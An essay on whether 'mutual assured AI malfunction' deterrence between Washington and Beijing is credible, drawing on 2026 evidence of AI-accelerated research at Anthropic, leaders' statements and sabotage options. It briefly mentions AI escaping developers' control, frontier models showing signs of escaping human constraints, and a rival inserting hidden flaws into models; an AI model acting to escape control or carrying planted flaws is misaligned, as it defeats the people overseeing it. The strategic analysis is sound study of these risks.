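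METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up AI development. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

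The researchers themselves may be working much faster than this suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, makes a rough calculation:

1. Progress depends on better methods as well as more computing power. If better methods alone are to double overall progress, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
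3. Good ideas become harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a labour speed-up of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If Cotra is roughly right, a foreign government that judged a company's progress only by its released models would underestimate how much had changed inside the company.

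Anthropic also has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it either by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by coming to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and further acceleration likely. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

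People with unusually good access disagree about when this happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. By early November, Cotra thought that it had been. A day before the filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain.

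A government that had promised to attack when an American company doubled its pace of progress would therefore have had to decide whether the doubling happened in July, in November or not yet. Abecassis was right on this point, and no foreign power could easily defend starting a war over the difference between a 1.97-fold increase and a twofold one.

Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that nobody has crossed their line, since they distinguish fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted kind. But that line may also be blurred. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. If other companies adopt the same rule, humans might supervise AI research long after AI systems were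 doing nearly all of it. A rival would then have to decide when supervision had become so slight that the research counted as fully autonomous.

The 2026 figures support Mazarr's view that progress comes in many steps, but undermine the idea that those steps will be slow. In six months, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%. In "Research acceleration", published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets that date, foreign governments will have had about 18 months' notice.

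Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both forecasts extrapolate far from a short trend, but a government planning for its last chance to act can't ignore them.

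Mazarr's other point holds up better. The 2026 figures measure the speed of AI research, and a state would still need factories and tests before it could use a new weapon. This may leave rivals some time after a breakthrough if the danger is domination. But an AI that escaped its developers' control might do great harm without new factories.

### How much warning a rival would get

The 2026 disclosures also suggest that timely intelligence would be hard to get. In an October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own work until afterwards. A week later, Zinner notes, it added that this had already happened. The company said much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", since the research behind a model is finished before anyone can measure how good it is.

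Outside experts did not do much better. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

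A spy might see documents that METR did not, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to get 11 weeks of cooperation from a rival's leading company. If full automation led to superintelligence in a few weeks, the last chance to act would pass before an investigation like METR's was finished, whereas two years would leave time for several.

Openness would help, but companies have good reasons to limit it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. Beijing would want much the same evidence to judge how close an American project was, and publishing it might help Chinese companies catch up. Even with the evidence, Beijing might not be sure what it meant, because METR thought much of the redacted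 material had several plausible interpretations.

This makes it doubtful that a rival could keep its chance of missing the deadline below the 27% in the example. A very large fleet of AI researchers would need a lot of chips and electricity, which are easier to see than a change in the pace of progress. But the data centres running them could also be serving millions of ordinary customers.

### Why governments might be keeping quiet

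If these steps endangered other states' survival, one might expect a government to threaten force over them. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted later that year that states would make such threats, but named no government that had. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms so far. One public call for force came from a private citizen, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries that agreed to halt frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

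The lack of public threats counts against the claim that MAIM already exists, since a company is unlikely to hold back because of a threat it has never heard. Anthropic told investors about its threshold in a public document, which it would probably have been more reluctant to do if it had expected the news to provoke an attack. This is weak evidence, because companies selling shares have to disclose their risks.

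Silence is much weaker evidence about what a government would do later. A state that meant to wait for its last chance would have reasons to say nothing now. An early threat might not be believed, might reveal what the state's spies knew, and might commit the state to a red line it later preferred not to enforce. A state planning covert sabotage would not announce it either, and diplomats may deliver warnings in private.

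Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government would eventually strike. If a government that would eventually strike stays quiet at this stage 80% of the time, and one that would never strike stays quiet 95% of the time, then silence lowers the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 46%.

But a government that stays quiet too long makes its eventual threat harder to believe. Dulles announced his policy before most of the challenges it was supposed to prevent. If a government first names its red line a few weeks before its last chance to strike, the builder will have only those weeks to judge whether the threat is serious, and will already have seen the government let every earlier step pass.

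## What Washington and Beijing think is at stake

A builder deciding whether to take a threat seriously has to guess how frightened its rival is. American and Chinese leaders met twice in the autumn of 2026 and discussed AI both times, so outsiders have some evidence about what each government fears and what each probably thinks the other fears.

### Beliefs about the other side's beliefs

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception and gives leaders' beliefs about AI more weight than what it can actually do. He mentions Japan in 1941, when desperation led the government into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel much the same desperation.

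Mueller's distinction explains why a state might attack, but whether its threat deters anyone also depends on how frightened the builder thinks the state is. Suppose the United States is the builder and China makes the threat. Washington might think that Chinese leaders who feared for their survival would attack with a probability of 0.5. If it sees a 0.1 chance that they have that fear, it expects an attack with a probability of 0.05. If it sees a 0.7 chance, the probability rises to 0.35, even if China is no more frightened than in the first case.

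The table shows the possible combinations, assuming for simplicity that a frightened state always carries out its threat and that a builder stops if it expects an attack.

| | Builder thinks its rival fears for its survival | Builder thinks its rival is protecting its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rival fears for its survival | The builder stops and nobody attacks | The builder carries on and the rival attacks |
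| Rival is protecting its companies | The builder stops because of a bluff | The builder carries on and nothing happens |

A war can start when the rival's threat is sincere but the builder sees only commercial competition. People who think of AI as a product tend to assume that everyone else does too, so they take a foreign government's talk of survival as a complaint about market share. If the builder is itself afraid of superintelligence, it will readily believe that its rival is too, so a state that only wants time to catch up can bluff by pretending to be terrified.

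In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. Each government has to expect sabotage or war if it develops AI beyond a certain point, which depends mostly on whether it thinks its rivals see such AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that somebody will always fail to "get the word", a phrase associated with the Cuban missile crisis.

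Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to be persuaded in time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM already exists. A rival can attack vulnerable data centres, but the builder can't infer from their vulnerability that the rival wants to.

### Why claiming to be frightened proves little

The obvious remedy is for the frightened government to announce that its survival is at stake. But a bluffer would announce that too.

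Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Chinese leaders fear for their survival, and Beijing then declares that they do. A frightened government might make that declaration 90% of the time, and a government that only wanted to slow a competitor might make it 80% of the time, because it is easy to make. The declaration would raise Washington's estimate only to about 33%. If Beijing instead did something that frightened governments do 50% of the time and governments that only want to slow a competitor do 5% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 81%.

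An act can distinguish a frightened government from a bluffer if it requires a greater loss than a bluffer would accept. In the earlier example, a frightened government expected to lose 40, on a scale where 100 is the end of the state, even if it attacked at once. Suppose a commercial competitor would lose only 5 if the builder went ahead, and that some act would raise the chance of the builder stopping by 0.5. The frightened government would accept a loss of up to 20 to perform that act, and the competitor up to 2.5. Both would do it if the loss were 1, so the builder would learn nothing, but only the frightened government would do it if the loss were 10.

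One such act would be an offer by one country to stop its most advanced research, under inspection, if its rival did the same. The leading country would give up much more than the country behind. Beijing would therefore learn a good deal from an American offer, though mainly about American fear of losing control of AI, since a United States that feared only Chinese dominance would want to keep its lead. Washington would learn less from a Chinese offer, because a pause benefits whichever country is behind.

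Military spending would be better evidence that a state feared domination, because worry about market share gives a government no reason to build more missile submarines or scatter its launchers. But nuclear powers also do these things for ordinary reasons, and they hide many of the details.

Leaders can also make promises that they would be embarrassed to break. Mueller discusses such commitments as a way to deter attacks on one's own AI projects, and the same logic applies to threats against someone else's projects. He notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats in the past decade, so those building the AI may not take such a threat seriously.

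Real policies are harder to interpret than these examples. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the November meeting. The limits cost American companies sales, so they might show real alarm about Chinese AI, but a country might also impose them to protect its technology industry. In June, Washington was still making an exception for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to a report on the Chinese news site Guancha. A government convinced that a Chinese lead would be fatal would probably have hesitated to allow those sales, unless it thought they would keep China dependent on American suppliers.

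### What people in China say

The strongest Chinese warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on the journal's website, so its publication was probably deliberate.

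Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports Sheehan's view in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, with two cautions: some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

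The essay is also poor evidence that China fears American domination. 青原 describes the danger to human survival as a cross-border problem that no country can handle alone. Its complaints about other countries concern export controls and exclusive clubs, which 青原 blames for widening the gap between rich and poor nations and destroying trust. As a remedy, 青原 suggests starting with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and asks governments to stop stretching national security to cover AI and to stop putting their own security above that of others. A government preparing to justify an attack on a foreign AI project would want to argue almost the opposite.

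President Xi Jinping has used milder language. In July he said AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency 新华社, added that a horse without reins might become a wild one that humans can't control. Beijing wants AI to spread as well as to be controlled. The same article lists plans to train 5,000 people from developing countries in AI and to open cooperation centres with several groups of states.

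Many Chinese writers expect a long contest over who uses AI best. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes AI mainly as a man-made tool for raising productivity. 周 also reports that the technical gap with the United States keeps narrowing, and cites three leading Chinese companies that let anyone download their best models. People who think they are catching up have less reason to fear an American monopoly. Jiang Yuhao, a scholar whose views appear in ChinaTechNews's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), doubts that the huge American investment in AI has done much for industries outside technology. Two commentators at the business news service Yicai, in *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, accept superintelligence as a goal but see many obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence.

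The journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). In it, Sheehan says that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, whereas Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. Sheehan thinks China's political leaders have not reached the conclusion that AI safety researchers reached long ago. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suggests that each country's vision reflects what it already has: chips in America and factories in China. As a result, neither may recognise what the other is building.

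Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, citing the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) also describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. According to jacquesthibs, by November the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

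A threat against a project that might produce superintelligence depends on the threatening government's belief in superintelligence. A company working hard on self-improving AI may just want a better product, and its founders don't decide whether China goes to war. The few people who would decide have said little in public about what an American lead would mean for them. A Chinese leader who said that America might soon be able to destroy the Party's rule would be admitting weakness at home and abroad, so the lack of such statements is only modest evidence that nobody in Beijing thinks so.

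### What American leaders say

President Donald Trump has dismissed the danger of losing control of AI. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump described fears of human extinction as "things that won't happen". He estimated that America was about a year ahead of China and treated that lead as the main security concern. A week later he mocked the people making such warnings and promised to speed up, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that, on another occasion, he said the only guardrail needed was a president with a high IQ.

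Vice President JD Vance was a little more careful. He criticised "doomerism" and said AI would not become Skynet, the computer system that takes over nuclear weapons in the *Terminator* films. But he warned that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, as IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports. On 29 September the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with several leading companies, so the administration acts as though AI carries some risk.

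Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who describes himself as one of the main people in charge of American AI policy, talks about survival, but in connection with China. In June he called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. According to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*, he added that a Chinese lead would make America's strategic strengths irrelevant and its military spending insufficient to protect it.

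Taken literally, this is the fear that Hendrycks and colleagues think would lead a state to attack. But Bessent concludes from it that America should build faster. The administration often gives such warnings when arguing against restrictions on data centres, and an official who only wanted more data centres might say the same. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts the claim itself, for much the same reasons as the nuclear sceptics.

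If Bessent sincerely believes that losing the race would finish America, he should at least suspect that Chinese leaders think losing it would finish them, and so he should find their threats quite easy to believe. He hasn't drawn that conclusion in public. In June he said that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead, and that America must therefore stay ahead.

Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military power, because an insecure rival may believe the exaggeration. Bessent does the opposite. If Beijing takes him at his word, it learns that a senior American official expects the winner will be able to overpower the loser, and that America intends to win.

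### How each side explains away the other's fears

So far, Chinese commentators seem more inclined to mock Bessent than to panic. In the headline of its report on his June speech, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), Guancha (观察者网) accuses him of talking nonsense. One sarcastic headline can't show what officials think, but it shows how easily a claim about survival can sound like an excuse for holding China back.

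Warnings about losing control of AI meet similar doubts. In September, Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Chinese state media reported the warning. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates one of these reports, from the *Global Times*. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, a commentary in a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes the American debate as a fight over commercial interests and the power to write the rules, with every side trying to "manufacture risk narratives". In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in the Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke says that Beijing rejected the September warnings as "fearmongering". She thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart.

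Vance reached much the same conclusion as Zhou. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that when American AI companies asked for regulation, he called it a "Trojan horse". If the vice president suspects a hidden motive when American companies say AI might kill everyone, he would presumably be at least as suspicious of the Chinese government. A sincere Chinese threat based on fear of losing control would probably belong in the top right corner of the table.

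### The meetings in Washington and Shenzhen

Talks could correct such misreadings if leaders told each other plainly what they feared. Trump and Xi met in Washington from 24 to 26 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions. There were no major breakthroughs, but according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

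Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general, so the name does not show that the two governments had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the strict sense. Three days after the summit, he ordered federal agencies to replace the older term and gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the switch, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

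The ambiguity of the word "superintelligence" could make it hard to issue a clear threat. If Beijing warned Washington not to build superintelligence, an American official might wonder whether it meant a system that could overpower China or a consumer chatbot. The ambiguity also makes the public record harder to interpret, because an American speech about the risks of "super intelligence" may concern only hacking or fraud.

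Bessent described the dialogue in November as protection against shared dangers, but warned that the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed superintelligence again and agreed on "minimum guardrails", but gave no definition, BigGo Finance reports. Trump still opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi again asked for cooperation on safety and human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

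Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

An agreement about AI in military decisions would not stop either country from building a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory. The public accounts of the two summits don't mention any warning that one country might attack the other's AI projects, though the leaders may have said more in private. A government could later use the incident channel to explain what had alarmed it before using force. But neither government has said publicly that it left Shenzhen knowing what would make the other attack.

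### Which fear would make a threat believable

Both governments now talk at times about keeping AI under human control, but this doesn't show that they share the fear on which MAIM depends. A government that fears losing control of AI has different reasons to act from one that fears losing to a rival.

If both governments feared losing control of AI, they would have much to gain from helping each other. They could share safety methods, report incidents and agree to slow down. A government that persuaded its rival that a project was likely to escape control might not need to make a threat, because the rival would have its own reason to stop.

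A shared fear of domination has nearly the opposite effect. If China persuades America that superintelligence would let its owner overpower everyone else, America has more reason to take a Chinese threat seriously, but also more reason to want superintelligence. Bessent's speeches show that this fear encourages racing. Safety research can't remove it, because the feared AI obeys its owner. A country that fears domination has to catch up, find some protection, accept its rival's promises or attack.

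Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat either fear as enough for MAIM. They are right in one important case, when one government fears losing control of AI and the other doesn't. China might come to think that America was building AI that no one could control and that its president regarded the danger as a hoax. Persuasion would have failed, and an attack might look like the only option left. But Washington would be especially likely to dismiss the threat, since it would not believe in the danger that provoked it. The threat would be more convincing if China first stopped its own companies' work on self-improving AI.

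The statements of autumn 2026 look a little like this case. Chinese officials and Party writers speak more readily about losing control of AI, while American leaders speak more readily about losing to China. But the Chinese statements are far from threats, since they call for cooperation and continued development.

The country that is behind has the most reason to threaten an attack, and in 2026 that is China. Bessent's remarks would make an American threat against a Chinese project somewhat more credible, if Beijing believed them, but America has little need to make one while it is ahead. For a Chinese threat to be credible, Washington would have to believe that Chinese leaders expect American AI to destroy their state, and those leaders have given very little public reason to think so.

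Views in Washington and Beijing could change quickly. Mueller points out that governments have little influence over beliefs about AGI compared with companies, which have strong incentives to make it sound revolutionary to attract investors. An unexpected result from an American model might also frighten Beijing more than anything Trump told Xi. Washington might not notice the change until Beijing acted on it.

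## Whether lesser attacks would be enough and whether a rival would yield

If Beijing decided to act against an American AI project, it would probably use hackers before missiles. Massive retaliation gave Washington less choice, because a president facing a small attack had few options between accepting the loss and using nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a frightened government could start with espionage or covert sabotage and escalate only if it had to.

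This makes the threat easier to believe, but even a threat that everyone believes can fail if the attacks do too little damage or the rival would rather be attacked than give up.

### How cheap attacks make a threat believable

The following invented numbers describe a state that faces a 0.6 probability of ruin from a rival's project, with ruin again counted as a loss of 100. The row for missile strikes repeats the earlier example of a strike on an AI project.

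| Attack | Risk removed (r) | Risk created (q) | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss created | Smallest feared loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.15 | 0.05 | 15 | 5 | 33 |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Wider war | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 80 | More than 100 |

Sabotage prevents five times as much loss as it causes, so it would make sense even if the state had underestimated the risk of war by a factor of four, whereas missile strikes would do more harm than good if the state had underestimated their risk by a factor of two. A rival that doubts the state's judgement will therefore believe the threat of sabotage more readily, but sabotage only lowers the danger from 0.6 to 0.55.

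In the last column, a state that feared a loss of only 25 would still carry out sabotage, which suggests that the threat doesn't depend on existential stakes. It is credible mostly because the attacker would lose little by carrying it out. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they observe that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job even when little is at stake. They are explaining why states would act against a superintelligence project, but the same states would do much of this anyway. Survival stakes matter more for a missile attack, which a state would carry out only if it feared a loss of at least 60.

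The risk of war from a cyberattack may not be so low. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China took that seriously, the American threat might deter China from carrying out its own threat. This is a particular difficulty for Hendrycks and Khoja, because they cite the American nuclear threat as a reason why nobody has taken down the power grid, yet the MAIM ladder includes cyberattacks on the power plants that feed data centres.

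Wildeford and Delaney also describe a strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked its AI projects. This would extend Dulles's policy to data centres, and Kaufmann's objection to that policy would still apply. Few people would believe that a president would start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run, especially if nobody could prove who had corrupted it. The threat would be more believable as a response to missiles landing in Texas, so it would probably deter violent attacks but do little to deter covert sabotage.

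However, covert sabotage can also cause a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. A saboteur who stayed out of military systems would avoid most of this danger, but the armed forces may also rely on the targeted AI company's models.

The ladder also gives a state time to show that it is serious. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so Washington might dismiss a purely verbal threat. A series of increasingly damaging attacks would be harder to dismiss, and the two governments could negotiate between attacks. Massive retaliation offered no comparable way to demonstrate seriousness, since even a small nuclear war would have been very destructive.

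### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would achieve deterrence by denial. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If saboteurs damage the model, the developers will probably notice and go back to the last good copy, which would delay the project but not end it.

Attacks on the hardware have a similar problem. The Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. Data centres contain different kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which people playing the American and Chinese governments sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides commonly kept going, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking, espionage or even missile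 strikes halted AI development. Such games are weak evidence about real sabotage because the organisers decide how well each attack works, but they show that players under attack don't automatically stop.

Abecassis argues that if sabotage would only delay the project, it would not discourage a state that hoped to dominate the world, so the threat would also have to include attacks on things unrelated to AI. That would be deterrence by punishment, because bombing a port, for example, would not stop a training run.

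Missiles might work better, but they would have to hit many targets. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in an earlier RAND essay that the whole threat lacks credibility for this reason. In Mazarr's restatement, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions a nuclear option that avoids hitting each target. A few warheads exploded high above the United States would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could wreck electronics and the power grid over a wide area, which he thinks could set AI development back by years. It would also cut power to millions of people, and an American president would have to decide within minutes whether more warheads were coming. Such an attack belongs in the bottom row of the table.

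Hendrycks and Khoja think the target is much easier than this. The most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and slow it in the race.

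The two sides are partly answering different questions. An attacker that wants to interrupt one company's training run may need to hit only a few sites. An attacker that wants to keep the whole country from building superintelligence must also deal with every other data centre that could take over the work, including those that will open next year. If a country's computing power doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back about a year, and destroying 90% sets it back a little over three years. The government could shorten the delay by seizing chips from ordinary businesses and giving them to the damaged project. Cutting off the supply of new chips would slow rebuilding but leave companies with the chips they already had.

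So the evidence suggests that attacks would delay a rival's project rather than stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept this, because they hope only that MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement with inspections.

Suppose each year of delay brings a one in ten chance that the danger ends, because governments reach an agreement or researchers learn how to keep superintelligence under control. A one-year delay then lowers a danger of 0.6 to 0.54, so r is 0.06. For a six-month delay, r is about 0.03. One act of sabotage with a q of 0.01 would therefore be worthwhile if it caused a six-month delay. If the same delay took four such acts, their combined q would be nearly 0.04, which is more than r, so they would not be worthwhile.

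The risk also grows if a state has to repeat its sabotage. One operation a month for five years, each with a 1% chance of starting a ruinous war, would carry a combined risk of about 45%, compared with 30% for the missile strikes. The risk of each operation might fall as the two countries got used to sabotage, which seems to have happened in Abecassis's exercises, or rise as the operations became more damaging.

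Some attacks may help a rival without delaying the project. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into an American model, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use its best AI for military purposes, which would make a decisive strategic advantage harder to gain. A rival could also steal the finished model. That would narrow the gap between the two countries, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of the AI and might increase it, because another government would then be running the same dangerous system.

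Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to change how a rival does its research. If attacks fell mainly on fully automated research, companies would have a reason to keep more humans involved. This seems to be the proposal's most achievable aim, because the rival would have to give up only one method, not the entire project. The attacker would still have to know which method a company was using, and companies under pressure might hide it.

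Hendrycks and Khoja say that if the rival responded by protecting its data centres and refusing to negotiate, other states would have good evidence that it was belligerent. But RAND's researchers recommend similar protection as a way of preventing war. A government that moved its chips into a bunker might be planning to dominate the world, or it might only be defending them against repeated attacks.

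Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if such protection made AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Victims can repair the weakness that each hack exploits, so using these lesser attacks may gradually eliminate them as an option. Delaney says that people who favour MAIM might therefore want American companies not to adopt the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that a frightened rival could hack a project instead of bombing it. American officials would probably find this hard to accept, since the same weakness could let criminals or terrorists steal the models.

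### Why a rival might believe the threat and carry on

Even a rival that is certain an attack will come has to decide whether stopping is better than being attacked. Rehman and his colleagues observed, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that stopping entails "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its AI programme either way. If it carries on, the attack might fail.

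An army that expects to lose a battle has a good reason not to fight, since its soldiers would die for nothing. A company whose training run fails loses a lot of money, but perhaps not much compared with what its government thinks is at stake. A threat of denial therefore works here only if the attack does some further harm or the rival gets something in return for stopping.

The table gives invented losses for a state that is building superintelligence and believes its own survival depends on the result:

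| What the builder does | What the threatener does | Builder's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Carries on with its own project | 60 |
| Carries on | Sabotages the builder's project | 45 |
| Carries on | Bombs the builder's data centres | 65 |
| Stops | Stops too, under inspection | 10 |

A builder that is certain of sabotage carries on because stopping alone would be worse, and even one that is certain of missiles only slightly prefers to stop. If it thinks missiles and sabotage are equally likely, it carries on, because its expected loss is 55, compared with 60 from stopping alone. An offer to stop together makes a much bigger difference than a more violent threat, because it lowers the loss from stopping from 60 to 10.

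The demand Dulles made in 1954 was much easier to obey than the one made under MAIM. Moscow and Beijing could refrain from invading their neighbours and remain as secure as before. Under MAIM, a government would have to give up something it may think it needs to survive. Existential stakes therefore make a threat against an AI project more credible than massive retaliation was, but they also make the demand behind it harder to obey.

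Whether a rival would yield depends heavily on the threatener's own behaviour. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. But he thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise see mutual deterrence as a way to slow both countries, whereas sabotage in an ordinary race slows only the rival.

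Governments may also be more cautious than the table assumes. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders are often averse to risk and might refuse to gamble on superintelligence if they were likely to lose a huge investment or start a war, even if the average result looked good. But he also thinks fear might make them take risks they would normally avoid, and governments might be reluctant to restrain private companies because doing so could ruin their chance of winning.

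The United States and China may also see unequal stakes. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it into a race. If they are right, America could stop without letting another country win, and a fairly mild threat might persuade it to. But Washington would have to believe this, and Bessent's speeches suggest that at least one senior official doesn't.

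### The "suicide region"

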